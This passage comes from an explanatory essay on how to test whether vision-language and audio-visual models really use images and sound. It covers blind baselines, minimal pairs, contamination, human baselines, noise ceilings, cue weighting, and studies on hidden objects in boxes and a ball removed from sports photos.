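Even a good blind score measures only what a model can already do without visual input. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set" to Expose Exploitable Non-Visual Shortcuts*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured what a model could learn from a benchmark's own regularities. They trained a text-only model on four fifths of a benchmark's questions and answers, scored it on the remaining fifth, and repeated this until they had scored every fifth. Before this training, the model got about 25% on the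 multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, which tests spatial understanding from video, and about 24% on MMStar, which its makers had filtered for questions that need the image. After training, the scores were 39.1% and 29.5%, a gap that the earlier scores did not reveal.

The regularities are easy to find. More than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions have the answer 2. In another benchmark, CV-Bench, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 depth questions that mention them. These regularities matter in practice because developers often train models on data from the same kind of generator. When Brown and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 10,000 questions in the style of VSI-Bench, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it.

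Some tests do pass a blind check, meaning that models score poorly without the images or videos. GPT-6 Astra, the best model on Guo and colleagues' questions, fell from 53.6% to 6.6% without them, and it answered only 4 of the 522 questions correctly on all three blind attempts. Six open models in *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?* (2026) scored between 1% and 9% without images, however the researchers phrased the questions.

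A low blind baseline shows that the text alone does not produce the score, but the model may still be relying on what is typical of the kind of scene shown. It might use the photograph only to recognize a living room, then answer that the socket is behind the sofa because sockets usually are. A high blind baseline is also inconclusive, since a model that could answer without the image may still use the image when it is provided.

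### Changing one thing at a time

An ablation removes one source of evidence and keeps the rest. With the two boxes, testers can mute the video or play the sound over a blank screen. If muting doesn't change the score, the sound gave the model nothing it couldn't get elsewhere. If the score drops, the model wasn't relying on the images alone.

A model that does better with both sound and picture than with either alone may not be combining them. It might rely on the sound when the sound is distinctive and on the picture otherwise. To rule this out, testers need items that can't be answered from the sound or the picture alone. They can also check how much the model's probabilities change. If its probability for the long box falls to 10% after the thump, instead of about 60%, the model is using the sound but giving it too much weight. A model may also make up the missing sound when given only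 the picture, much as Asadi and colleagues' models made up missing pictures.

Minimal pairs are a stronger test because they keep the evidence in place and change only the fact that decides the answer. *A Shortcut-Aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer et al.) matches each video with a similar-looking one for which the same question has the opposite answer. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both. Random guessing scores 25%, while a model that always gives the usual answer to a question scores zero because it gets only one video in each pair right. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model at the time scored 40.2%.

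*TimeBlind* (2026) uses pairs of clips that look nearly the same frame by frame but differ in how events unfold. Each of its 600 groups has four two-way questions, and a model must answer all four correctly, which random guessing would do 6.3% of the time. People succeeded on 98.2% of the groups and Gemini 3 Pro on 48.2%. Gemini is so far above chance that it must be using some information from the motion, but it is still far from reliable.

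A model cannot get both items of a minimal pair right by relying only on what they have in common, including the wording, the setting and what usually happens in such settings. It could still use a shortcut based on how they differ. For example, if testers edit one photograph in each pair, the model might respond to traces of the editing.

Repeating and rewording test items helps deal with luck and memorised phrasing. Average accuracy hides much of both. When Song and colleagues reordered the answer options, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy typically varied by about 5% across the orderings, but its chosen answer changed on 37% of the items in a typical benchmark. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found the same pattern in text models by asking each question 20 times on its own and 20 times with irrelevant material added. The averages held steady while individual answers changed, and the questions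 whose answers changed were mostly different from one model to another.

Consistency alone is weak evidence of reasoning, because a model that always answers "the long box" is also consistent. Repeating and rewording questions is most useful in combination with minimal pairs. The model should then keep its answer when only the wording changes and switch when the relevant fact changes.

### Longer problems and newer ones

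Another control is to test on problems longer than any the model trained on. *On Locality and Length Generalization in Visual Reasoning* (2026) describes training on pictures with 2 to 10 switches, where the task is to work out their combined effect. The VLM Qwen2.5-VL-3B became accurate within that range and got sharply worse beyond it. *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game* (2026) tests models trained on at most 30 swaps on games of up to 100.

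Success on longer problems rules out memorised sequences and rules that only work for short problems, but not shortcuts that work at every length. Liu and Lee point out that with two cups, the ball's final position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even. A model could therefore win a game of 100 swaps by counting them, without tracking the ball. Failure is harder to interpret because a longer video also demands more perception and memory. People who think models can reason but are held back by something else would expect the same drop in accuracy as people who think models match patterns.

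Test items written after a model's training data ends are meant to deal with contamination, where the model gets information about the answers other than through the ability being tested. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five kinds. The training data may contain the item itself, the source it was based on, later news of how things turned out, or so many similar items that the model knows the template. The model may also find the answer during the test, for instance by searching the web. Keeping items private prevents only the first kind, while new items about new events prevent the first three. Neither helps when the model already knows the template, which is a real danger with standard puzzles like the shell game.

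Angulo and colleagues' remedy for a familiar template is to vary details that shouldn't matter, such as names and numbers, and report how much the score changes. For hidden objects, testers could vary the colours of the boxes, the furniture in the room or which side the long box is on.

Many researchers also compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff and treat a drop as a sign of contamination. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) showed that this comparison can be unreliable, using two kinds of questions made from mathematics and physics papers. On fill-in-the-blank questions taken from the abstracts, three models of the time scored 3.5 to 5.3 points worse when the paper came out after their cutoff. On multi-step problems that a language model had written from the papers, eight models scored about 2 points better on average on papers from after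 their cutoff. So a model may have seen the source material even if its scores don't drop. These were text questions, but rewriting could presumably hide contamination just as well when the source is a photograph.

### Collecting human answers

Testers need human answers to show that the items are solvable and to compare with the models' answers. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 101 reports that introduce visual question benchmarks and found that 52 had no human baseline. Only one stated a time limit for the people it tested.

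The conditions under which people are tested can decide whether a model counts as "superhuman". Kang and colleagues gave people 960 questions from ten benchmarks, each reduced to two options. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and only then read the question got 66.9% right. People who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 models, 13 beat the first score and 6 beat the second. On V\*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues' participants, who saw each image at a fixed size and could not zoom in, reached at most 60.6%.

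Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first, letting them take their time, giving them the same options as the models, and allowing zoom where details matter. They also want researchers to report how many people answered each item and how much those people agreed. Tests that involve several senses should give people the same video and sound as the models, played the same number of times.

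### The chance level

Small tests make lucky models look capable. Suppose a model takes a test of 50 questions with three options each and gets 42%. Chance is 33.3%, and one standard error, the typical size of the luck in a guesser's score, is

√(0.333 × 0.667 / 50) = 0.067, or 6.7 points.

A score of 42% is only 1.3 standard errors above chance. A guesser would do at least that well about one time in eight, and if five models were all guessing, at least one of them would do so about half the time. With about 120 questions, 42% would be two standard errors above chance.

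Liu and Lee tested five models on 65 real shell-game videos, after removing any that gave away the answer. The best model, GLM-4.6V-Flash, got 42%. One standard error is 5.8 points, so they were right to call this close to chance.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent, but often they are not. Song and colleagues estimated that 200 questions from a typical video benchmark have only as much variety as about 32 distinct ones, so the true uncertainty can be much larger than the formula gives. Guessing can also score higher than one divided by the number of options. Answering "2" to every counting question in VSI-Bench, for example, is right more than half the time. Testers should therefore compare a model with the best fixed answer as well as with random guessing.

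### Accuracy and human agreement

Accuracy measures how often a model is right, and human agreement measures how closely its answers follow people's, item by item. Suppose people and a model each get 80 of 100 items right. If they miss the same 20, they are both right or both wrong on every item, but if they miss entirely different ones, they agree on only 60. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore make very different kinds of mistakes.

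Researchers often summarise this with error consistency:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is how often two parties with these accuracies would agree if their errors were unrelated, which here is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If both miss the same items, κ = 1. If they miss entirely different items, their observed agreement is 0.60 and κ = (0.60 − 0.68) / 0.32 = −0.25.

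A model can be accurate but make different errors from people, because it may solve items in a way that people don't. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) compared 45 vision models with ten people at naming objects from their silhouettes. Thirty-four of the models were more accurate than the people, but only four of those matched people's error patterns as well as people match each other's. SigLIP, a model that matches images with captions, was more accurate than the people but shared few of their errors. CLIP, an older model of the same type, was about as accurate as the people and made nearly the same errors.

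A model can also agree closely with people and still be inaccurate, particularly when the evidence is misleading. If the mat is in the short box but all the evidence points to the long one, a sensible person and a model that reasons well will both be wrong. Shared mistakes like this about hidden objects are some of the best evidence that a model uses the clues as people do. They aren't proof, because people also have habits, and a model may have learned them from what people write.

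### The noise ceiling

People's judgements differ, so even a perfect model of human judgement cannot match a sample of people perfectly. The noise ceiling is an estimate of how close such a model could get.

Say that 40 people each rate, for a large set of scenes, how likely it is that the mat is in the long box. A researcher splits them at random into two groups of 20, averages the ratings in each group, and correlates the two sets of averages across the scenes. Suppose this split-half correlation is 0.80. The average of all 40 people is steadier than the average of 20, and the Spearman–Brown formula estimates how much steadier:

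reliability = 2 × 0.80 / (1 + 0.80) = 0.89

This means that about 89% of the variation in the averages comes from real differences between the scenes, and the rest comes from who happened to be in the sample. A perfect model could explain at most that 89%. The share of variation explained is the square of the correlation, so the highest possible correlation is √0.89, or about 0.94.

Some researchers report the noise ceiling before taking the square root. *VIPBench* (2026), a test of whether models judge voices as listeners do, gives a noise ceiling of 0.705 for the share of variation explained, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.84. Comparing a model's correlation of 0.75 with the 0.705 would wrongly suggest that the model had beaten the ceiling.

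In practice the ceiling is often much lower than 0.94. *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026) compared a model with people's ratings of how safe places in a set of images looked. The split-half correlation was 0.356, which gives a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of about 0.73. The model's correlation with people's ratings was 0.262, roughly a third of the ceiling, so noise in the ratings explains only part of the shortfall. More raters would raise the ceiling from an estimated 0.37 with one rating per image to 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

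A model's answers can also be noisy. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) accounts for this by multiplying the two reliabilities before taking the square root. If the model in the mat example had a reliability of 0.90, the ceiling would fall from 0.94 to √(0.89 × 0.90), or about 0.89. Averaging several of the model's answers to each item would raise the ceiling part of the way back to 0.94.

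## Combining sight, sound and words to identify hidden objects

The example of the two boxes and the yoga mat comes from an experiment in which Ying and colleagues showed people two- or three-second videos of someone lifting and shaking closed boxes, then asked which objects were in which box. Viewers had a written list of the hidden objects, and they could see how big each box was and hear any rattles, thumps or jingles from inside.

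Ying and colleagues started with 25 scenes, each with two boxes and two to five household objects such as mugs, plates, laptops and water bottles. The objects varied in shape, size and material so that they would make different noises. For each object, 54 people rated both boxes on sliders from 1 to 100, and the two ratings always added up to 100. The researchers then dropped five scenes on which people disagreed too much, leaving 20.

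In one scene, a water jug, a water bottle and some coins are in two boxes of different sizes, and a viewer needs more than one kind of evidence to tell which box holds what. From the picture, the jug seems to be in the larger box, because it might not fit in the smaller one, but the coins would fit in either. The jingling shows which box holds the coins, but the jug and the bottle sound alike.

### Scoring every placement

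Ying and colleagues wrote a program that plays the same game. It uses three neural networks to turn the evidence into numbers:

- Llama 3.1 70B, a language model, receives the names of the objects and returns their likely dimensions, weights, materials and rigidity. It also returns standard deviations for some of these, since pillows, for example, come in many sizes.
- Gemini 2.0 Flash, a VLM, receives the first frame of the video and estimates the dimensions of the boxes.
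- CLAP, a model that matches sounds with text, receives the sound of each box along with the names of the objects, and returns a probability for each name.

The rest is ordinary probability. The program lists every way of placing the objects in the boxes without leaving a box empty. With N objects and K boxes, the number of placements is

K! × S(N, K)

S(N, K) is a Stirling number of the second kind, the number of ways to divide N objects into K non-empty groups, and K! is the number of ways to assign those groups to the boxes. With two boxes, three objects have 2 × 3 = 6 possible placements and five objects have 30. Ten objects in three boxes would have 55,980, so listing every placement soon becomes slow.

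The program treats all placements as equally probable beforehand and then scores each one:

P(H | O, A) ∝ P(O | H) × P(H | A)

H is a placement, O is what the picture shows, A is the sound, and ∝ means "is proportional to". To estimate P(O | H), the program draws random sizes for the objects and boxes 1,000 times, using the estimated sizes and their standard deviations, and counts how often everything fits. For P(H | A), it multiplies together CLAP's probabilities for each object in its assigned box.

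Bayes' rule normally uses P(A | H), the probability of the sound given the placement. To calculate it, the program would have to predict how a jug and some coins sound when shaken together. Sound classifiers instead give P(H | A), the probability of the placement given the sound, which is proportional to P(A | H) when all placements are equally probable beforehand.

Finally, the program adds up the scores for each object. The probability that the jug is in the large box is the total score of all placements that put it there, divided by the total score of all placements.

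### An example with three objects

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the jug fits in the large box but has only a 0.1 probability of fitting in the small one, while the bottle and the coins fit in either. From the sound of the large box, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.45 to the jug, 0.45 to the bottle and 0.10 to the coins. For the small box, it assigns 0.15, 0.15 and 0.70.

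| Large box | Small box | Fit | Sound | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| jug, bottle | coins | 1 | 0.45 × 0.45 × 0.70 | 0.1418 | 70.4% |
| jug | bottle, coins | 1 | 0.45 × 0.15 × 0.70 | 0.0473 | 23.5% |
| jug, coins | bottle | 1 | 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.15 | 0.0068 | 3.4% |
| bottle | jug, coins | 0.1 | 0.45 × 0.15 × 0.70 | 0.0047 | 2.3% |
| bottle, coins | jug | 0.1 | 0.45 × 0.10 × 0.15 | 0.0007 | 0.3% |
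| coins | jug, bottle | 0.1 | 0.10 × 0.15 × 0.15 | 0.0002 | 0.1% |

The jug is in the large box in the top three rows, so the probability that it is there is 0.97. The bottle is in the large box with probability 0.73, and the coins are in the small box with probability 0.96.

Without the sound, the probability that the bottle is in the large box falls to 0.36, even though the bottle fits equally well in both boxes. This is because the jug is almost certainly in the large box and the small box can't be empty, so the small box must hold the bottle, the coins or both. Only one of those three arrangements puts the bottle in the large box. If the program allowed empty boxes, the probability would be exactly 0.5.

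From the sound alone, the probability that the bottle is in the large box is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. Averaging 0.36 and 0.75 would give 0.56, well below the program's 0.73. The jingling indicates that the coins are in the small box, so that box isn't empty and the bottle no longer has to be there. Evidence about the coins has therefore changed the answer about the bottle, which Ying and colleagues call a second-order effect. They think Gemini 2.0 Flash missed it in the real jug scene.

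### What the correlations show

The program's probabilities correlated with people's ratings at 0.78. A version that used only the sound reached 0.55, and one that used only the picture reached 0.52. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which received the whole video with sound and the same instructions as the people, reached 0.31. In a scene with a yoga mat, a laptop and a pillow, Gemini put all three in the same box, while people and the program spread them out.

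Gemini also supplied the box sizes for the program. The picture-only version, which relied on those sizes, matched people's answers more closely than Gemini's own answers did. So Gemini estimated the boxes well enough to support better answers than it gave. This could be because this kind of inference needs an explicit model of the scene, or because of another problem, such as poor use of the soundtrack or trouble expressing uncertainty as a number. Testing one old model on one task can't separate these explanations.

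The sample is also small, with 20 scenes of two to five objects each, or 40 to 100 objects in total. With 70 objects, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.08 to 0.51 for a correlation of 0.31, and from about 0.32 to 0.67 for a correlation of 0.52. The program's lead over Gemini is too large to be due to chance, but Gemini's deficit against the picture-only version might be due to chance. These intervals are also too narrow, because they treat objects in the same box as independent.

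Dropping the scenes on which people disagreed makes the comparison cleaner but narrower. People may disagree because the evidence is weak, and when it is, a careful reasoner should answer close to 50. On the 20 scenes that remain, the noise ceiling is roughly 0.94 or higher, so the program still fails to account for a good deal of people's judgments. Ying and colleagues noticed that people were sometimes confident where the program was uncertain, and suggest that people judge the weight of the contents from how the box moves, which the program does not do. The program also had trouble with mixtures of sounds, such as plastic among metal.

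Some of that trouble may come from the way the program uses CLAP. For each box, the classifier divides a total probability of 1 among all the objects on the list, so when a box holds two objects, a loud one can leave little probability for a quiet one.

The assumption that sight and sound are independent once the placement is fixed simplifies the calculation but is not quite true. A jug that only just fits in a box has no room to slide, so it makes less noise than it would in a larger box. An exact calculation would therefore score size and sound together. The program also gives sight and sound equal weight, which Ying and colleagues list as a limitation, since people probably trust a distinctive sound more than a vague one.

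The biggest gap is that the experimenters knew what was in the boxes but compared the program only with people's ratings, so the correlations don't show how often the program or the people were right.

Vibrations can reveal more about a container's contents than people can hear. A separate project with a similar name, *What's in the box? Revealing Object Layouts Inside Opaque Boxes* (2026), trained a network called WhisperBox on the vibrations of one visible side of a container. Without anyone touching or moving the container, the network reconstructs a two-dimensional map of where the contents are, even for objects it had not encountered in training. A VLM that used sound very well might therefore give correct answers that differ from people's.

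### Working out who took the snack

People also combine sight and sound to work out what someone did out of view. In *Whodunnit?*, Wu, Brockbank and colleagues (2024) showed 90 people the floor plan of a home with two characters in it and asked which one had fetched a snack from the fridge or watched television. Some participants saw a picture of the home after the event, which might show crumbs on the floor or a door left open. Others heard the footsteps, doors and fridge, and others got both the picture and the sounds. The study used 20 scenarios and collected 30 answers for each version of each scenario.

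The score was how close the slider came to the correct end of a 100-point scale, so leaving it in the middle scored 50. People averaged about 61 with one kind of evidence and 69 with both. GPT-4 averaged 60 and 64, close to people. GPT-4V, which accepts pictures, averaged 49 and 51, no better than leaving the slider in the middle.

GPT-4's pattern of answers differed from people's in a way its average doesn't show. Its accuracy on each item correlated only 0.37 with people's, and GPT-4V's correlated 0.17. Wu and colleagues also built a program that simulates many trips each character could have taken and works out what traces and sounds each trip would leave. The more of a character's simulated trips match the actual evidence, the more likely that character is to be responsible. The program's correlation with people was 0.87.

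Both GPT models and the simulation program read the sounds as a text list, such as "step" sixteen times, then "fridge opened". Only the people had to listen. The result doesn't measure how well these models perceive sound, but it does show that GPT-4 could fail even with perfect information about the sounds. In one scenario, sixteen steps each way pointed to the character who started farther from the fridge, and GPT-4 did not use this when it also had the visual evidence. GPT-4 also read the layout of the rooms as text, with coordinates, while GPT-4V had to get it from the pictures. That probably explains part of GPT-4V's lower score.

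People were not always right. In one scenario, the crumbs lay nearer one character's room, but the soundtrack had ten footsteps to the fridge and 22 back, so either character could have wandered. People who saw the crumbs and heard the steps mostly relied on the crumbs, and did worse than people who only heard the steps. GPT-4 was far more accurate than people in this scenario, and a model built to copy human judgements would have repeated their error.

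Both studies give good evidence that people's judgements resemble the calculations in their programs, but they are too old to show what current VLMs can do. They also share a design risk, because the researchers who wrote each program also designed the scenes. The scenes may therefore suit the program's assumptions, for instance that people usually take efficient paths.

### Weighing each cue by its reliability

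For decades, psychologists have studied how people combine their senses, mostly with simpler tasks. A ventriloquist's voice, for example, seems to come from the dummy. Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, recount how psychologists at first took such effects to mean that one sense dominates another. When later experiments blurred what people saw, the dominant sense changed. The accepted explanation is now that people weight each sense by its reliability.

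Suppose sight and hearing each give an estimate of where a bang came from. The best weighted average gives sight the weight

w_sight = (1/σ²_sight) / (1/σ²_sight + 1/σ²_sound)

where σ is the typical size of that sense's error. Say that sight places the bang at 0 degrees with a typical error of 1 degree, and hearing places it at 6 degrees with a typical error of 2. Sight gets a weight of 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and the combined estimate is 1.2 degrees. If fog raises the error of sight to 4 degrees, its weight falls to 0.2 and the estimate moves to 4.8 degrees.

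Ma, Wang and Fountas (2025), in *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, tested nine models against this standard, using text and pictures. In one task, a model had to estimate the distance between the ends of a path through a maze from a written description, an image or both. GPT-5 Mini was almost perfect with the text alone, so it should have nearly ignored the picture when it had both, but it gave the picture too much weight and did worse than it needed to. Llama-4 Maverick made smaller errors than the formula predicts. This is possible because the formula gives only the best weighted average, and a model can combine cues in more complicated ways. Models that were good at using single cues were not always good at combining them, which is what people who treat reasoning as several separate abilities would expect.

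Xie and Alanwar ran a similar experiment on six models, which had to judge a marker's position from a picture with a ruler and a sentence that gave a slightly different position. They varied how blurred and noisy the marker was. All six models gave the picture more weight when its ideal weight under the formula was higher, but usually still too little. The average weight on the picture ranged from 0.01 to 0.49 across models, against an ideal of 0.15 to 0.54. The two models that were worst at reading the ruler fell furthest below the ideal.

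Barua and colleagues asked what rule the models follow. They gave four open models questions such as "What color is the sky?", with a passage that described a grey sky and a photograph of a blue one. Then they blurred the photograph or replaced words in the passage, in every combination of six levels each. They measured how strongly a model favoured each answer with the passage alone, the image alone and neither, and tried to predict its preference when it had both:

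s = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

Here s is the log odds of the passage's answer, e_T and e_V are the strengths of the evidence from the text and the image, and π₀ is the model's preference before it receives either. The two β weights allow for bias towards text or images.

The researchers fitted the rule's weights on cases where at most one source was damaged and tested them on cases where both were. The rule explained 80% to 86% of the variation in three models' preferences and 69% in the fourth's, Gemma 3. A rival rule, in which a model follows whichever source makes it more confident, explained much less. So these models combine evidence from both sources instead of relying on one. Adding a term that let the text and the image interact barely improved the fit.

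This rule also explains why VLMs can seem to rely too much on text. In these tests, the passage stated its answer directly, while the model had to interpret the image, and the passage provided 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the image. Two of the models gave images more weight than text but could still follow the text.

That is evidence against the prediction that the most familiar cue decides the answer and a conflicting cue changes little. But these questions are simpler than the box game, because both cues are about the same fact. In the box game, the picture gives information about size, the sound gives information about material, and the location of one object affects the location of another. In the example with the jug, an observer who added up the visual and auditory evidence about the bottle without considering the other objects would give a probability of 0.63 that the bottle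 is in the large box, instead of 0.73. A model could follow Barua and colleagues' rule exactly and still miss the effect of the other objects.

### Questions that need both sound and picture

Many newer models take in sound directly, but tests of whether they combine it with the picture have often been weak because models could answer many of the questions from the picture alone. In *OmniReasoning*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3.5-Plus without sound on four audio-visual benchmarks, and it still answered between 45% and 69% of the questions correctly. Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, a related model that did receive the sound, scored 5 to 16 percentage points higher.

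Lin and colleagues therefore built 1,150 questions that require both sight and sound. In one, a model has to work out a birth year from an age mentioned aloud and a date on a calendar, then compare that year with an engraving inside a ring. They tested a model on each candidate question with no video, with only the sound, with only the picture and with both, and kept the question only if the model succeeded with both and failed in the other three cases.

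They also checked whether the models were simply using the sound for some questions and the picture for others. They counted the questions each model got right from at least one source alone, and compared this total with its score when it had both. On open-ended questions about the video, Gemini 3.1 Pro got 14.7% right from the sound alone, 7.5% from the picture alone, 20.8% from at least one of the two, and 46.9% with both together. Across three models, the gap between the last two measures was 9.9 to 26.7 points. The smaller gaps were on multiple-choice questions, where counting either source gives a model two chances to guess correctly, so the open-ended gaps of about 26 points are the better measure.

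This is the strongest evidence here that recent models combine sight and sound. They are still far from reliable, since the best model tested, Gemini 3.7 Flash, got 57.6% of all the questions right. Lin and colleagues' filter guarantees some gap for models that resemble the one it used, but it is unlikely to fully explain a gap this large on three different models.

A model could still answer a question like this correctly by guessing right at one step of its reasoning. To address this, *EvaOmni* (2026) requires models to mark the stretches of sound and video that support their answers. This would also help with closed boxes, where a model could mark the moment when the coins jingle.

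The questions in Lin and colleagues' example depend on speech and written text. Identifying a hidden object from its noise takes a different skill, because the information is in the sound itself rather than in words. *How Much Physics Can Vision Learn from Audio?* (2026) points out that impact sounds carry information about a material that its appearance can't reveal. There is some evidence that models can use this information. *OmniFysics-Nano-V2*, a model meant to understand the physical world through several kinds of input, did better with sound and video together than with either alone on every benchmark its technical report (2026) lists for this comparison.

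### Guessing the sound from the picture

Models can also describe a sound convincingly without using the audio. A model that sees a skateboarder crash onto concrete can reasonably guess that there was a thud, whether or not the soundtrack has one. Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Vision Speaks for Sound* by muting some videos of accidents, replacing the soundtracks of others with sound from a different video, and shifting the sound of others in time.

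On the original videos, Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly reported that there was sound 100% of the time and that it matched the picture 94% of the time. It detected the silence in only 13% of muted videos and the mismatch in 18% of videos with the wrong soundtrack. Five of the six models reported nonexistent matching sounds for more than 80% of the muted clips, and Qwen3-Omni never detected the silence. Each original video and its altered copy form a minimal pair, because a model that always answers "yes, there is a matching sound" would score perfectly on the originals.

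In Lin and colleagues' test, Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the models that gained about 26 points from having both sources. The two results are compatible because a model can use sound when a question depends on it and still not check the soundtrack when the picture already suggests what should be there.

The same could happen with the closed boxes. If the written list includes coins, a model might report a jingle that isn't in the soundtrack. Testers could swap the order of the two boxes' sounds. A model that uses the soundtrack should then change its answer about which box holds the coins, while one that guesses from the boxes' sizes and the list will give the same answer as before.

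At least one small model takes in information about sounds that it then leaves out of its descriptions. In *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?*, Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni 3B videos with mismatched soundtracks. Its descriptions of the sounds scored 23%, compared with 60% on videos with their own sound. But when the researchers decoded the model's internal activity, it scored 61% for containing the right sounds. Blocking the picture's influence in the later layers improved the descriptions. The 23% and 61% come from different kinds of output, a written caption and a set of decoded words, so the exact size of the gap means little. The improvement from blocking the picture's influence is more persuasive, and is what one would expect if an existing ability were being suppressed.

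Wen and colleagues also improved Qwen3-Omni's accuracy at judging whether sound and picture were in sync, from 34% to 83%, by training it on 10,000 examples, many with altered soundtracks. It barely improved at noticing silence or a wrong soundtrack until they added examples of those too. This supports the view that the models have several separate abilities, since a single general habit of checking the soundtrack should have improved all three skills.

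People can tell roughly where a noise comes from partly because they have two ears, but most models take in sound as a single channel, which loses the direction. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hear, Localize, and Reason*, simulated rooms with sound for two ears, in which the source might be visible, behind furniture, in the next room or out of the camera's view. They sometimes attached a sound to the wrong kind of object, so that a model that heard a hair dryer couldn't find the source just by looking for one. Existing models did poorly, including commercial ones that take in a single channel, and a model with an added two-channel input did much better. These failures reflect how the models receive sound and are little evidence of whether they could reason about it.

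### Reading handwriting without ink

In *The Unwritten Benchmark*, Yadav, Yilmaz and Yang (2026) hid words instead of objects. They filmed people writing letters on white paper with a dry pen, which scratched audibly but left no mark. They joined the clips into words of two to five letters and asked people and models to name each word from the sound, the silent video or both. The score was the share of letters that were correct and in the right position.

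People got 81% of the letters right from the silent video, 77% with sound added and 19% from the sound alone. The best model score in any condition was 10%, by Gemini 2.5 Pro from the sound alone. About one letter in eight in ordinary English text is an "e", so answering "e" for every letter would score roughly 10%. The models were probably guessing, even though the prompts told them how long each word was. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Omni often answered with common words such as "the" and "apple" whatever the video showed.

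The data are too weak to support Yadav and colleagues' conclusion that the models are bad at combining sight and sound. They emphasise that adding sound to the video didn't help the models and sometimes lowered their scores. But a model that gets nothing from either source has nothing to combine, and the differences between scores of 4% and 8% only reflect different ways of guessing. Sound also lowered people's scores, mainly for cursive writing, where they fell from 66% to 57%. With 20 people giving 15 answers each, even that drop could be partly chance.

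The models were also old by the time the benchmark appeared in August 2026, with GPT-4o dating from 2024 and Gemini 2.5 from 2025, so the results don't show whether newer models would fail. Still, people did far better than these models on the silent video, and the gap is more in following movement than in combining senses. Yadav and colleagues suspect that the models treat a video as a collection of separate pictures, which would lose the path of the pen. Many of the human participants copied the movements with their fingers while they watched, which suggests they were doing something closer to simulation.

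## Locating a hidden thing or guessing the usual place

In the box game, the mat can only be in one of two places. Most hidden things could be in many places, and people narrow the search by combining what usually happens with what they can see in the scene. Someone looking for the ball in a photograph of a soccer match might start near the players' feet, because balls are often there. But if all the players are looking up, the ball is probably in the air. A model that has only learned where balls usually are will still place it near the players' feet.

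### A photograph with the ball removed

Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Spot the Ball*, turned an old newspaper puzzle into a test of this ability. They took 50 broadcast frames each from soccer, basketball and volleyball, used an image generator to paint over the ball, and checked by hand for leftover clues such as the ball's shadow. They then drew a grid of 6 rows and 10 columns over each picture and asked which cell the ball had been in.

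Any cell that the ball had touched counted as correct. The ball touched 2.27 cells on average in soccer, 2.08 in volleyball and 2.42 in basketball, so a random guess among the 60 cells would be right about 2.26 / 60 = 3.8% of the time.

Fifty people per sport made three guesses at the ball's location in each picture, and they were right 20% to 34% of the time, depending on the sport. None of the four models tested (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B) scored above 17%. The best model score was more than four times chance, and people's scores were five to nine times chance. People probably missed most of the time because a single frame often isn't enough to tell where a fast-moving ball is.

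The choice among the three prompts made little consistent difference. The first only asked where the ball was. The second added that the players' positions and where they were looking could help. The third had the model describe the players' locations, gaze and posture, then gave it those descriptions and asked where the ball was. With the third prompt, Gemini got its best result in soccer and its worst in basketball. The models also mentioned gaze more often, but their guesses didn't reliably improve.

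A model can describe a scene and still choose the wrong location for a hidden object. For one volleyball picture, GPT-4.1 mini put the players at the net in the third row of the grid and concluded that the ball was just above the net, but then chose a cell in the fifth row, well below the players. With the other two prompts, it had chosen two different cells in the third row.

All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the version Balamurugan and colleagues presented in 2026 at CVPR, a computer-vision conference, tests the same four. Newer models are better with the visible parts of such scenes. In *Stepping VLMs onto the Court* (2026), which asked spatial questions about unaltered sports pictures, some commercial models came close to human scores. Trouble seeing the players is therefore less likely to hold the newest models back, but this result doesn't show that they could find the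 missing ball.

### Near a player or near the middle

Balamurugan and colleagues conclude that the models relied on rough habits, such as guessing near a player or near the middle of the picture. The evidence that the models favored spots near players is good. About 90% of the models' guesses were near a player (within 8% of the length of the picture's diagonal), compared with 65% to 75% of people's guesses and only 52% of the actual balls.

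The evidence for a bias towards the middle is much weaker, because people had it too. Balamurugan and colleagues divided the share of guesses that fell in a central block of 15 cells by the share of balls that were there, so a ratio above 1 means too many central guesses. People's ratios were 1.16 in soccer, 1.60 in volleyball and 1.09 in basketball. These were higher than the models' ratios in 11 of the 12 comparisons, the exception being Gemini's 1.70 in volleyball, so people didn't do better at the task by avoiding the middle. In basketball, all four models guessed the middle less often than the ball was there.

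Guesses can also be too concentrated. Balamurugan and colleagues measured this with normalised entropy, which is 0 if every guess falls in one cell and 1 if the guesses cover all 60 cells evenly. Raising 60 to the power of the entropy gives the equivalent number of evenly used cells. In volleyball, people's guesses had an entropy of 0.768, equivalent to about 23 cells, and Gemini's and GPT's were equivalent to 18 or 19. Llama guessed mostly the same few places across 50 different pictures, with an entropy of 0.420, equivalent to fewer than 6 cells.

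This is the clearest sign of a location habit in the study, but it needs checking because Qwen's figures for spread and central guesses are almost identical to Llama's in all three sports. That is surprising for models from different companies, and it could be due to a mistake in the analysis.

### Sockets, handles and boxes
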